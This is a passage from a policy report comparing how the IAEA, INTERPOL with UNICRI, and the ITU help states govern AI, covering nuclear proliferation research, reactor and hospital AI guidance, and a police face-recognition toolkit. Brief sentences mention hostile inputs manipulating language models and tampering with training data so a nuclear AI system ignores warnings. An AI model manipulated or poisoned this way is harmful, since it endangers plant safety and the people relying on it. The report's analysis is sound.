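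The IAEA comes closest to checking safety in its peer-review missions. Specialists from several countries spend a week or two with a regulator or at a power plant, compare what they see with the safety standards, and write a report with recommendations. Integrated Regulatory Review Service missions, such as the one Thailand received in 2025, review the regulator, while Operational Safety Review Teams review a plant. A smaller type of mission, which Colombia received in March 2025, covers the regulation of radiation sources and is probably the most relevant to states without reactors.

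States invite these missions, whereas ICAO chooses which governments to audit. Invited reviewers may get franker answers, because the hosts asked for advice and won't have their airlines banned abroad for what they say. A regulator can also use a critical report to get more money from its finance ministry. But governments with something to hide need not invite anyone. The IAEA gives no score, so outsiders can't compare states or follow one over ten years as they can with ICAO's percentages. It also has nothing like the airline bans that made Thailand rebuild its aviation authority. Invited review probably helps most when regulators already want to improve.

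### Did the help spread weapons?

A civil nuclear programme could help a state build a bomb. The dangerous part is the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use. A plant that enriches uranium slightly for a reactor can enrich it further for a weapon, and a reprocessing plant can extract plutonium from spent fuel. A civil programme also trains physicists and engineers, creates an agency that may want a bigger budget, and gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment.

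In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested whether states that received technical aid from the IAEA were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Earlier research had mostly studied aid that one country gives another, although the IAEA's programme was the most widely available source. They assembled a data set of the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They hypothesised that some of the aid makes a weapons programme cheaper, and so makes a government more likely to start one.

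They singled out projects related to the fuel cycle. Getmansky uses the same set of projects and defines it as the IAEA's categories for the fuel cycle and for nuclear engineering and technology, excluding waste management. The set would include training in how to make reactor fuel but not an isotope scanner for a hospital.

Brown and Kaplow found that fuel-cycle aid was a statistically and substantively significant factor in decisions to seek weapons, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern and that the effect was large enough to matter in practice. This is uncomfortable for the IAEA because its aid is supposed to reward states for giving up weapons.

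Even a large relative effect can leave the absolute risk small, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one state in a thousand starts a weapons programme in a given year, and that fuel-cycle aid triples the chance. Then 997 out of a thousand aided states would still not start one that year. On the usual lists, only around ten states have begun to seek nuclear weapons since 1972, so moving the start date of two or three of those programmes could change a statistical result noticeably.

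Selection is a harder problem, because a government privately considering a bomb has a good reason to ask the IAEA for fuel-cycle training. The aid then arrives before the weapons programme becomes visible, so in the data it looks like a cause even if the government would have gone ahead without it. Researchers can't adjust for this secret intention. Industrial development could mislead in a similar way, although researchers can adjust for income. Getmansky finds that fuel-cycle aid goes to relatively well-off members, which are also the states with the factories and engineers to attempt a weapon.

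Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If the IAEA turns down the most suspicious requests, as it did with Iran in 2006, the riskiest states drop out of the group that received aid, which makes the aid look safer than it would without the screening. The best way to separate these effects would be to compare applicants that got aid with similar applicants that were refused, but the public data show which states received projects, not which ones applied.

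I think the finding is still useful to anyone running an aid programme, even if selection explains it. If the states that want weapons are the ones that ask for fuel-cycle training, the request is a warning sign, and the agency should examine it more closely.

### The case that help can get in the way

Three years earlier, Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, had argued for a nearly opposite effect. He criticises the view that recipients get everything a supplier gives. He points out that much technical skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't pick it up from a manual, so a good deal is lost in the transfer. He also thinks a weapons programme depends on whether scientists are willing to spend years on a secret project that much of the world disapproves of.

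Foreign training changes those scientists' options. Hymans uses the economist Albert Hirschman's scheme, in which people unhappy with an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. A physicist who has worked abroad has colleagues and job offers there, so leaving becomes easier. Complaining also becomes less dangerous, because a government that needs its few experts has to listen to them.

His test case is Yugoslavia under Tito, whose nuclear programme received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when there were few controls on how recipients used it. These conditions make it a good test of whether foreign help reliably leads to bombs. Hymans found that the programme's international ties made its scientists less loyal to the regime and more likely to object or leave, and that this hastened the programme's collapse.

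We can't tell from one country how often this happens, and a government that withholds its physicists' passports might avoid the problem. Hymans accepts that civil cooperation advanced some states' capacity for weapons while it held back others. He also reports that the statistical literature was already divided. Matthew Fuhrmann had found that ordinary civil cooperation made proliferation more likely, while Philipp Bleek had found a negative association between civil aid and acquiring nuclear weapons in some of his models. Bleek did not believe that the aid caused this, and suspected a missing variable.

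Six years later Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared states that were producing nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, with states doing neither. States with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to acquire them if they did.

Miller accepts that reactors make it technically easier to build a weapon, and explains the result by two political restraints. First, a secret weapons effort is more likely to be discovered alongside an energy programme, which involves regular purchases from foreign companies, large buildings that intelligence agencies can watch, and usually IAEA inspections. Second, a state that depends on foreign suppliers for its reactors has more to lose from sanctions. He calls his evidence for both mechanisms preliminary.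 The lack of a statistically significant result also does not rule out a modest effect, particularly with so few cases.

Miller's finding and Brown and Kaplow's can both be right, because they measured different things. Miller looked at whether a state had power reactors or was building them, but a government can receive fuel-cycle training without building one. A few dozen people trained in fuel chemistry are much harder to keep track of than a large reactor under inspection, which may well be a poor place to hide work on a bomb.

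Miller attributes the restraints he describes largely to governments that had worried about proliferation since 1945 and built controls around the technology. So his results support civil nuclear aid that comes with inspections and a credible threat of sanctions, but provide much less evidence about aid without them.

None of this research concerns AI, and the comparison is limited. A face-recognition system needs no rare material that an inspector could weigh, and a government that misuses it usually breaks no treaty as clear as the one on nuclear weapons. Two lessons still seem to apply. First, the skills for checking a technology overlap with the skills for running it, so police officers whom an international body has trained to test face-recognition cameras also know how to deploy them. Second, some of the governments keenest on such training may want it for bad reasons.

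Hymans's mechanism can also undermine capacity building. If training abroad helps scientists leave, it weakens a weapons programme, but it can also leave a safety regulator without staff. A ministry with four technicians that sends one on an excellent AI course may soon lose that technician.

### Politics in who gets projects

The IAEA describes its projects as a response to need, but Getmansky finds this only partly true. Poorer members are more likely to receive aid in agriculture and health, and politics also affects who gets help.

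She examined 157 member countries year by year from 2004 to 2012. She measured each government's closeness to the United States, the largest donor, by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly. She then checked whether countries were more likely to receive projects, and received more money, after joining the 35-member Board of Governors or bringing an Additional Protocol into force.

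Both steps raised the likelihood of aid, and in some cases the amount, but only for countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States. Getmansky interprets this as an exchange, in which aid goes to governments that would not cooperate without it. She also finds the result somewhat reassuring, since states that accept tougher inspections are at least easier to monitor.

A more innocent explanation is that a government that has just won a seat on the Board may submit more and better proposals, because it has diplomats in Vienna who know the staff and the deadlines. Getmansky can't rule this out because the data leave out refused requests. About a fifth of members received nothing in those years, and most of them were rich countries that don't apply.

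A very poor state that votes with the United States, or that has no nuclear activities worth inspecting more closely, has little to offer in this exchange. If the IAEA distributes help with AI through the same projects, need will probably be only one of the factors that decide which states get it.

### What the IAEA asks of reactor operators that use AI

The IAEA's fullest advice on AI so far is *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025. Most uses of AI in nuclear plants are still pilots, so the advice has come before the technology is widespread. One application is software that scans the large volume of data from ultrasonic and similar inspections and points a human inspector to possible flaws. Others predict when equipment will fail or search decades of maintenance reports.

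The IAEA wants operators to ask first why they need AI and whether another technology would do the job. They should then ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be, and whether another layer of protection would catch the error. Before development starts, they should also decide how much autonomy the system will have. A person may make each decision with the software's advice, supervise while the software decides, or have almost no role.

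A plant following this advice would first run the inspection software alongside the usual inspection, with people still looking at all the data, and compare the results. If the software did well on measures the plant had set in advance, the plant could let it take over some of the work, and would keep checking its performance for as long as it was in use. Staff would need training in what the software can't do and drills in working without it.

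The IAEA rightly points out that a person assigned to catch a system's mistakes is not a safeguard if they accept every recommendation. This applies far outside nuclear power, for example to a police officer who confirms every face match. A system's performance therefore includes its user's performance, which a test of the software alone will miss.

Where safety is at stake, the IAEA recommends usually choosing a more explainable model over a more accurate one, since the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to interpret. It also advises operators to keep AI separate from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, so that a software failure can't directly affect the plant's core. It urges particular caution with large language models, because operators have to build on models that others have trained, with little view of the training data, and because hostile inputs may be able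 to manipulate the models. These risks concern both frontier AI safety and plant safety, but the IAEA's advice addresses plant safety.

The guidance for regulators is shorter. They should sort AI systems by how much damage a failure could do, and examine the risky ones more strictly. They should make sure the people in charge of the systems are competent, and look again periodically as the technology changes. They should also check how an AI system affects the rest of the plant. If an AI tool that matters for safety relies on a particular sensor, that sensor may now matter for safety too, and the regulator may have to reclassify it. Operators should talk to the regulator early, even about a system that doesn't affect the plant's licence.

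These recommendations are sensible, and more specific than the UN principles on AI that ICAO has taken up. But they set no error rates or minimum tests, and are too general for an inspector to mark an operator as satisfactory or not. The IAEA states that they are experts' opinions, made without a consensus of all its members, and that they do not cover the safety and security of AI applications, which a separate publication will address. It was still preparing a document on those subjects in mid-2025. The existing advice discusses risk at length, but the agency has yet to publish the guidance on safety and security, which a regulator would most want to hold an operator to.

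The IAEA's statute makes it a promoter of nuclear energy, and this shows in the tone of its AI guidance. The guidance devotes a whole chapter to the benefits of AI for nuclear plants, and suggests that slow adoption may be due to people not sharing what they know. Another possible reason is that some tools aren't ready. In an annex, the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company describes its own AI systems and admits that it still can't validate some of them before delivering them to plants. A country buying its first reactor would depend heavily on its vendor for that validation.

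### Whom the reactor work reaches

In its advice on AI, the IAEA assumes that a regulator has staff to spare. It gives three examples of regulators preparing for AI. The Canadian, British and American regulators wrote a joint paper on principles. The British nuclear and environmental regulators ran a trial in which participants worked through mock safety cases for two AI applications. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a five-year plan that includes building a workforce skilled in AI.

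The people who wrote and reviewed the publication came from a similar set of countries. Apart from its own staff, the IAEA lists 57 contributors, of whom 24 worked in the United States, ten in Canada and nine in China. Only one was based in Africa, at Egypt's atomic energy authority, and none in a low-income country. This is understandable, since the subject requires reactors and AI specialists, but it means that few contributors had run a regulator with four technical staff.

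The IAEA has since organised this work more formally. According to the information sheet for the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, its AI working group has more than 130 experts from 30 member states and several international organisations. Its seven task forces cover human factors and knowledge preservation, cybersecurity, benchmarking, partnerships, safety and trustworthiness, training, and emerging technologies.

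Benchmarking may be the most valuable part of the guidance for small regulators. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with known answers, which lets a buyer compare vendors' products on the same data. A country with one plant will never record enough failures to test such software by itself. If operators elsewhere pooled their records, as the IAEA recommends, a small regulator could ask for a vendor's results on the common test and use them to question the vendor's claims. However, operators have commercial and security reasons to keep their records confidential, and the IAEA offers only suggestions for getting around this, such as removing identifying details.

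The IAEA scheduled the meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026, in Vienna and online. It invited talks on how to decide whether a particular AI product suits its intended use, and on what different departments in a nuclear installation need to know about AI. One purpose of the meeting was to hear from members about their needs.

However, the IAEA limited attendance at the meeting to members of the working group and states that operate nuclear power plants, are building their first or are well advanced in planning one. The working language was English. Attendance was free, but the IAEA had little money for travel and would normally pay for at most one person per country. About 30 of the IAEA's roughly 180 members have operating power reactors, and South Africa is the only African country among them. Most low-capacity states could therefore attend only if they already belonged to the working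 group.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025) describes a separate, broader research project, approved in April 2025, to find weaknesses in AI systems at nuclear facilities and work out how to protect them. For instance, an attacker might tamper with a system's training data so that it later ignores a warning sign. The project is also supposed to produce assessment tools and training, and one of its aims is to make countries "informed consumers" of AI. This is probably the right aim for a state that will buy its systems from abroad, and more realistic than teaching it to build them.

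Research organisations in every member state could apply to join the new project until 30 November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. In Kenya, Kisii University's *New Research Project on Computer Security For Nuclear AI* (2025) passed the call on to the university's researchers, though this shows only that the notice arrived. An earlier IAEA project on computer security at nuclear plants involved 13 countries. If the new one is of similar size, most member states will have to wait for its results.

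The IAEA has also named its first collaborating centre on AI for nuclear power, which is to help with reactor design, plant operations and training. The centre is at Purdue University in the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA designates first collaborating centre on AI for nuclear power*.

### Hospitals as the likelier route

In a country without reactors, the IAEA mainly helps hospitals, farms and laboratories. Its staff and trainees there work with X-ray machines, scanners and radiotherapy equipment. Manufacturers are building AI into all of these, so a health ministry may end up using AI simply because it replaced an old machine. Some of this software outlines a tumour and the organs around it so that doctors can aim the radiation, and some produces a clear scan from a smaller dose of X-rays.

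The hospital's medical physicist, who makes sure that patients get the intended dose, is best placed to check such software. Suppose a hospital receives a new radiotherapy system whose software learned to outline organs from scans taken in Europe on different machines. Before relying on it, the physicist could run it on the scans of 30 local patients, have a doctor outline the same organs by hand, and see where the outlines differ. An outline that is off by a centimetre could send radiation into healthy tissue. Checking takes a few days and very little equipment, but someone has to know that it is necessary, and the poorest countries may have only a handful of medical physicists.

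The IAEA held an expert meeting in February 2025 on using AI to protect patients from unnecessary radiation, and planned seven webinars on the subject. The first, in April, gave an overview, and the second, in June, explained the technology. A physicist in a country with no power reactor could find these more useful than the advice for power plants, and needs only an internet connection and some free time to attend. Webinars are a weak form of training, though, because no trainer stays on to help when the software's outlines look wrong. Attendance records also won't show whether any hospital tested its software afterwards.

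The IAEA has better tools in this field. Its cancer programme, Rays of Hope, gives regulators and hospitals technical support on radiation safety, and the agency's technical cooperation projects in health go mostly to poorer members. Its missions on radiation sources visit regulators in countries without reactors. Reviewers on these missions could ask each regulator which hospitals use AI in treatment and who tested it, then return later to see whether the answers had changed.

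## Policing: the INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit for responsible AI

ICAO and the IAEA have little to offer an interior ministry considering face-recognition cameras, but INTERPOL has written guidance for that decision. In June 2023 it published the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a small UN body that researches crime and trains officials. The European Union funded the work, and a revised edition followed in early 2024. The guidance is about AI, so there is no need to apply findings from another field. But INTERPOL has nothing like ICAO's ten years of audit scores, and it is hard to tell whether the toolkit has changed what any police force does.

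### Seven documents and five principles

The toolkit is free to download. It consists of a user guide and seven documents: an introduction, a set of principles, a roadmap for police chiefs, a readiness questionnaire, a risk questionnaire, a workbook for project teams, and a technical reference book (UNICRI, 2023). According to UNICRI, a group of experts met regularly from November 2020 to comment on the contents, and the two organisations also consulted police, companies, judges, prosecutors, human rights specialists and the public.

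The five principles in INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) are lawfulness, minimization of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Lawfulness underlies the others and includes human rights law. Before a police force interferes with anyone's rights, it needs a legal basis and a legitimate goal, and it must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Minimization of harm is weaker than "do no harm" because INTERPOL and UNICRI think police are sometimes justified in causing harm. Human autonomy covers privacy and keeping officers in charge of decisions. Fairness includes a way for people to challenge a result, and good governance means keeping records that an auditor could follow.

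The toolkit's guidance on face recognition is specific. Some systems are more than 99 percent accurate with good lighting and a frontal view, but can fall below 80 percent with side views or cheap cameras. Developers also choose how alike two faces must be to count as a match. Raising this threshold makes a system miss more wanted people, while lowering it makes the system flag more innocent people, who will more often belong to groups that were scarce in the training photographs. A ministry could ask a vendor about each of these points.

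Both supporters and opponents of face recognition cameras in public places could quote the toolkit. It would limit AI surveillance to situations where there is sufficient suspicion of crime and no less intrusive method. Live face recognition at a bus station seems to fail that test, because it scans everyone who walks past and hardly any of them are under suspicion. Yet a few lines later the toolkit describes a system at an airport or train station that checks every face against a list and deletes those that don't match, as a way to reduce the harm where such use is allowed.

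### How ready is the force?

Suppose the ministry's police force has 300 officers and wants to accept the vendor's offer of live face recognition, free for the first year. Its chief would start with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). Senior staff score its 57 statements, such as "We implement audits/testing and model evaluation for our AI systems", from 0 (untrue, or don't know) to 4 (very true). Of these statements, 18 cover culture, 21 cover people and expertise, and 18 cover processes. The total for each part corresponds to one of five levels of readiness.

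The scoring has some sensible safeguards. A "don't know" answer earns no points, and at least two people should complete the form separately, with the lower result counting.

A force can still score well without doing much. Seven of the 18 culture statements cover only what the force understands, is aware of or is familiar with, for example that AI may harm the public. A force that gives itself full marks on those seven and zero on the rest has 28 points, near the top of level 2. If it also claims to be prepared for pushback, it has 32 and reaches level 3, the level of agencies rolling out AI after a successful pilot, even though it has no policy, budget or training.

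The other two parts are harder to inflate because they cover things a force either has or lacks, such as a team that measures how well its AI performs. The small force would probably be at level 1 for processes. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that agencies at this level assess their needs, write an AI strategy, set up oversight, train staff, and look for partners, including technology providers. They do not recommend delaying a purchase until this is done. They do mention face recognition as something agencies take on at level 4, after simpler uses, so a careful reader would conclude that a level 1 force should not use it.

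Cansu Canca, a Northeastern University ethicist whose work underlies much of the toolkit, says more directly in Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* that an agency probably shouldn't be "super ambitious just yet" if it can't keep data safe, check for bias or monitor a system's risks. The level 1 advice would be better if it included this warning.

### How risky is the system?

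The force would then turn to the system itself, with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). Its 24 pairs of questions each cover one way that AI could hurt people, such as inaccuracy, bias in the training data or the lack of any means to challenge a result. The project team scores how likely the harm is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and how serious it would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). It then multiplies the two numbers:

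Risk score = likelihood × impact

A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 15 to 25 extreme.

For the question on inaccuracy, suppose the cameras scan 20,000 travellers a day and wrongly match one in 1,000 to somebody on the watchlist. The police would get 20 false alarms a day. If five wanted people also pass through and the system spots four, 20 of the day's 24 alerts are false. The vendor could still truthfully say that the system clears 99.9 percent of innocent travellers.

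One possible harm is the arrest of an innocent traveller. The table uses INTERPOL and UNICRI's bands, with invented scores, to show how a project team might rate this harm under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers act on every alert | 5 | 4 (severe) | 20 | Extreme |
| An officer compares the photographs first | 3 | 4 (severe) | 12 | High |
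| A trained face examiner compares them first | 1 | 4 (severe) | 4 | Medium |
| The same, but the team rates the impact as moderate | 1 | 3 (moderate) | 3 | Low |

INTERPOL and UNICRI want agencies to reduce every risk to the low band before accepting it. But likelihood can't go below 1, so a harm with an impact of 4 always scores at least 4, which is above the low band. Read strictly, the rule forbids any system that could cause a severe harm, however rarely, unless the agency can make the harm less serious. That would exclude most uses of face recognition that can end in an arrest. INTERPOL and UNICRI probably didn't intend this, since they explain elsewhere how to use face recognition well.

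In practice, the force could avoid the difficulty by changing one digit, the impact score. It could argue that police release a wrongly arrested person within hours, so recovery is fairly straightforward and the impact is only moderate. The people in charge of the AI project choose that score, and they presumably want the project to go ahead. They should consult lawyers and send the result to a "risk owner" with the authority to act on it, but the risk owner also works for the force. An outside audit is one suggested response to a risk, but the force is free to choose others.

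### What would stop the purchase

A medium or high score on either questionnaire calls for measures to reduce the risk. An extreme score calls for urgent action, which may include redesigning or discontinuing the system, but no score automatically stops a purchase.

The toolkit's strongest barrier to adopting a system is in its principles, where INTERPOL and UNICRI advise police forces not to buy or deploy AI if the law gives no clear basis for using it. Many low-capacity states have no law on face recognition, so an honest legal adviser could block its use on that ground alone. In an example about software that searches suspects' phones, INTERPOL and UNICRI also say that testing a system in the field is not by itself a legitimate goal. By the same reasoning, the vendor's free year at the bus station would be hard to defend if its purpose was to see whether the cameras worked.

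A project team would also fill in INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024). At the planning stage, the team must write down what accuracy it will accept and whether a cheaper or less risky option would do the same job. Managers then tick "Proceed" or "Do not proceed", or list improvements to make. The workbook sets no minimum accuracy, so a ministry without engineers would have to get a number elsewhere, most easily from the vendor.

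Staffing could be another obstacle. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024) recommends that only trained forensic face examiners use face-recognition systems. With 20 false alarms a day, the force would need an examiner on every shift, and it may not have one at all. Agencies that buy finished products, which the roadmap also covers, still need some technical staff to notice errors and switch off a failing system. The 2024 edition mistakenly omits the "not" from its warning against relying only on the vendor, so the text reads "an agency should rely exclusively on an external provider". The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but a hurried reader working in a second language might miss it.

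The roadmap does advise chiefs to define success in advance and to be ready to stop using a system that falls short, becomes unlawful or meets strong public opposition. The toolkit therefore offers plenty of support to a chief who wants to refuse the cameras, but completing every form would not prevent a chief from buying them.

### Who has used it

Before the toolkit's launch, INTERPOL and UNICRI (2023) announced in a factsheet that police from different countries would test the first edition in their daily work and that a second edition would follow later that year. They also promised training and certification for police forces.

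The toolkit's second edition came out, along with a web version, at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024 that more than 120 people attended (UNICRI, 2024). INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024) describes additions including examples to help officers judge how serious each risk is and more advice on writing an AI strategy. INTERPOL attributed the changes to wide consultation but did not report what any police force had found by testing the first edition. Those findings would have been more useful to other forces than the strategy advice.

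The next phase is AI-POL, which the EU also funds. According to the United Nations' *From Emerging Tech to Responsible AI* (2024), INTERPOL and UNICRI launched it in New York in November 2024 as a three-year project. The EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that AI-POL works with police in Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman. INTERPOL and UNICRI held the project's first workshop for police leaders alongside the global meeting in Curitiba, Brazil, in August 2025.

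The plan for the five countries goes beyond making the toolkit available to download. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL* includes workshops, a course for senior officers, help with the readiness assessment and with writing a strategy, and two pilot schemes on public trust. UNICRI's *AI-POL* adds talks with police leaders in their own countries and two further guides, one on generative AI and one on AI in counter-terrorism. Help with the readiness assessment may matter most, because an outsider's presence makes it harder for a force to overstate its understanding by scoring itself 4 out of 4. The planned activities don't include the certification promised in the 2023 factsheet.

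Northeastern reported that thousands of officers had trained with the toolkit, that Canca had led a session for 60 American police chiefs, and that the UN and INTERPOL would soon run executive training in five countries on three continents. These are almost certainly the AI-POL countries, which are in South America, Africa and Asia. The workshop in Curitiba has since taken place, and a UNICRI official said that the first leadership course would start in November 2025. UNICRI published a report on public trust in April 2026. Neither UNICRI nor INTERPOL seems to have released figures on how many senior officers took the course or what they did afterwards.

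INTERPOL had 195 member countries when it set up its AI lab, and any of them can use the documents, but only five get sustained help. None of the five is a low-income country. Brazil and India have large technology industries, and Oman is rich. American police chiefs have more support than almost anyone. Northeastern does not say where the thousands of officers work, so it isn't clear how many serve in forces like the one at the bus station.

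There appears to be no independent evaluation of whether the toolkit has changed police practice. AI-POL's intended results are that leaders have "developed the required capacity", that agencies have gained insight into their weaknesses, and that people are more aware. A force could achieve all of these without arresting fewer innocent travellers. INTERPOL and UNICRI could learn something about the decisions forces make by collecting completed questionnaires, but they ask only for a copy of any document that quotes the toolkit.

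### The argument for a police body

Police officers are often wary of outsiders who tell them how to work, so guidance from INTERPOL has an advantage over guidance from a human rights group or an AI summit. INTERPOL launched the toolkit at its own police science congress. The toolkit explains proportionality, the idea that a measure should be no harsher than its goal requires, by comparing it with decisions officers already make about using force. Odhran McCarthy, who works on AI at UNICRI, thinks, probably rightly, that the introductory material is the toolkit's most valuable contribution because it explains AI in terms that police already use.

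Police leaders from Nigeria or Oman would also be unlikely to attend a summit on frontier AI, where most discussion is about models they will never regulate. The AI-POL workshops cover systems they might buy next year.

The toolkit begins with whether a police force needs AI at all. Canca calls this the first question, because any new tool adds risk. INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that agencies may feel compelled to adopt AI when the benefit is unclear, and the workbook has a space for non-AI solutions. ICAO and the IAEA have little guidance this direct, although the IAEA does ask reactor operators why they need AI.

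INTERPOL can also argue that police were buying AI before it wrote any guidance. At the launch, INTERPOL (2023) pointed out that police already used AI systems extensively, and that many of these systems were not designed for police work. If police are going to install cameras anyway, it is better for their chiefs to understand thresholds and false matches.

### Objections and replies

The toolkit's most obvious weakness is that police forces don't have to use it, and nobody checks whether those who say they use it actually do. For AI, INTERPOL has nothing like ICAO's audits or even the IAEA's invited missions, and a police force that ignores the advice won't lose access to INTERPOL's databases. INTERPOL said at the launch that "national authorities retain full autonomy over their AI journey".

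*法執行機関の AI システム導入に向けた取組みと AI ガバナンス* (江間, 宇田川 and colleagues, 2023), a Japanese introduction to the toolkit by academics and lawyers, describes it as reference material that each country should adapt to its own institutions and customs. The point is practical, since Japanese police could not use the toolkit unchanged. In a state where nobody holds the police accountable, adapting it could also mean removing the parts they find inconvenient.

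INTERPOL didn't need anyone's agreement to publish the results of any field tests, or to make a human rights study a condition of the help it gives through AI-POL. It would presumably say that its members are sovereign and would never have agreed to anything stricter, which is true of inspections but not of these two steps.

INTERPOL favours police use of AI. It says on its website that it "embraces and encourages" the use of AI in police work and is equally committed to responsible use. Its introduction to its AI lab calls AI tools a growing necessity, and UNICRI's *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* describes AI as "already essential for many agencies". INTERPOL also helps with the UN programme that gives states software for screening air passengers, so its involvement in police technology goes beyond advice.

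The readiness questionnaire also favors adoption. Its five levels combine using AI responsibly with using more of it. An agency at level 1 has little or no experience of AI, while one at level 5 uses it widely across its core work. A force earns points for investing in AI systems. A force that studied face recognition carefully and decided against it would lose points on every statement about auditing or monitoring AI, because it would have none to audit or monitor. A police chief who wanted to show progress to a minister would therefore have a reason to buy an AI system.

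INTERPOL and UNICRI could fix this by scoring the quality of a force's decisions about AI rather than how much AI it uses. A force that refused AI in writing, with reasons and a risk assessment, could then reach level 5.

In an earlier report, INTERPOL and UNICRI acknowledged "very real and serious human rights concerns" about police AI and warned that it could badly damage public trust. They have responded that police should learn to use AI properly. Madan Oberoi, INTERPOL's director for technology, said at the AI-POL launch that the risk of leaving police without the necessary knowledge was "unaffordable". That is a good reason to teach police about AI, but a much weaker reason to encourage them to use it.

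Other critics of police AI focus on the people it watches. *Artificial Intelligence In Law Enforcement And Criminal Justice System*, a policy brief by Picolo, Wash and colleagues on police AI in general, asks whether the technology is necessary or appropriate in each context and calls for the communities most affected by mass surveillance to take part in decisions. The toolkit partly addresses this by advising police to consult the public before buying a controversial system and by including failure to engage with vulnerable groups among the 24 risks. But the police decide whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

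UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), which addresses public trust, recommends that police communicate openly about their AI systems and engage the public. It lists police culture, operational secrecy, vendor restrictions, and lack of resources among the obstacles. All four would be present at the bus station. The contract may not let the ministry read the system's logs, in which case the ministry would have nothing to disclose even if it wanted to.

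### Azerbaijan and the risk of cover

In a state where the police protect the government from its critics, training in responsible AI might improve the government's image while doing little for the public. Azerbaijan is a useful test because in June 2025 a court in Baku sentenced journalists from Abzas Media, an outlet that investigates official corruption, to seven and a half to nine years in prison.

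*UNICRI* (2025), an interview that the Azerbaijani news agency Report published that October, introduces McCarthy as a UNICRI officer for AI. The interviewer asked him how the toolkit could help Azerbaijan. He replied that its emphasis on organisational readiness most likely fitted well with Azerbaijan's strategy, as it would with that of any country preparing to innovate responsibly. He hoped UNICRI could involve Azerbaijan in a later phase of its work. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned the journalists or any other case in which the police had abused their powers.

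The interviewer asked how Azerbaijan could make its AI comply with international human rights standards. McCarthy recommended an early and honest self-assessment, in which an agency consults its legal department, human resources, ethics office and public information office. The toolkit advises the same, and this would be reasonable for a police force in Finland, but in Azerbaijan everyone on that list works for the agency under assessment. He could have added courts, independent lawyers or the press, though they would have struggled to assess the agency there.

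One interview should not be given too much weight. Azerbaijan was not taking part in AI-POL, UNICRI had given it no software or money, and there is no evidence that its police have cited the toolkit to defend a surveillance system. But the interview does show how little a government needs to benefit. A UN official's polite answer became a national media story about how well the country's plans fitted the UN's approach.

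Participation could also restrain a government a little. The toolkit advises that police should not deploy AI without a clear legal basis, and that defendants should learn which systems police used against them. A government can write its own legal basis, but INTERPOL and UNICRI also require it to meet international standards. An Azerbaijani defence lawyer could use this advice, but only before a judge willing to listen.

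Kazakhstan is a more serious case because it is one of the five AI-POL countries. More than 200 people died there in January 2022, when security forces put down protests. The project could do some good there if the police let outsiders see how they choose and test AI systems, and if UNICRI publishes what it learns, including which purchases went ahead against its advice. The EU says the project's help will be "human rights-compliant", but the list of intended results includes no published human rights impact assessment of any system that the five forces use.

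## Telecoms: ITU training and technical standards for AI

Engineers elsewhere decide much of what a face-recognition system does, such as which facial features it stores and how it sends them to a police database, before a police chief opens INTERPOL's questionnaires. Companies and governments write some of these choices into technical standards, at the ITU among other places. The ITU also trains people in AI. Either activity could help a ministry that can't test what it buys. Training might teach its staff to judge a system, and a good standard would reduce how much they have to check themselves.

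In November 2026, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states met in Doha to set its priorities for the next four years. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. Interoperable systems work together even if different companies made them. These aims are mostly about using AI, and "secure" could mean little more than protection against hackers. The delegates may have agreed to more, but only authorised users can read the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

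### Twenty thousand learners

The ITU announced its AI Skills Coalition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. The coalition is mainly an online catalogue of courses that partner organisations supply, with some sessions in person. The ITU aimed to train 10,000 people by the end of 2025. About a year after the launch, it reported 20,000 learners, more than 180 courses in 13 languages, and over 70 partners (ITU, *AI Skills Coalition*).

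The number of learners is twice the target, but the ITU didn't report how many finished a course, what jobs they do or where they live. An even spread would put about 100 in each member state. The courses range from primary-school lessons to graduate study, and the total gives equal weight to a child learning what AI is and a regulator learning to audit it.

Most of the examples the ITU publicised are about education. One partner, AI Academy Asia, trained more than 2,100 teachers, students and other educators, and a campaign in Mongolia trained 500 teachers. A $1 million project backed by Google and others will teach AI and robotics to children in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, some of whom will be using the internet for the first time. These programmes may be excellent, but they won't help anyone supervise AI for a decade or so.

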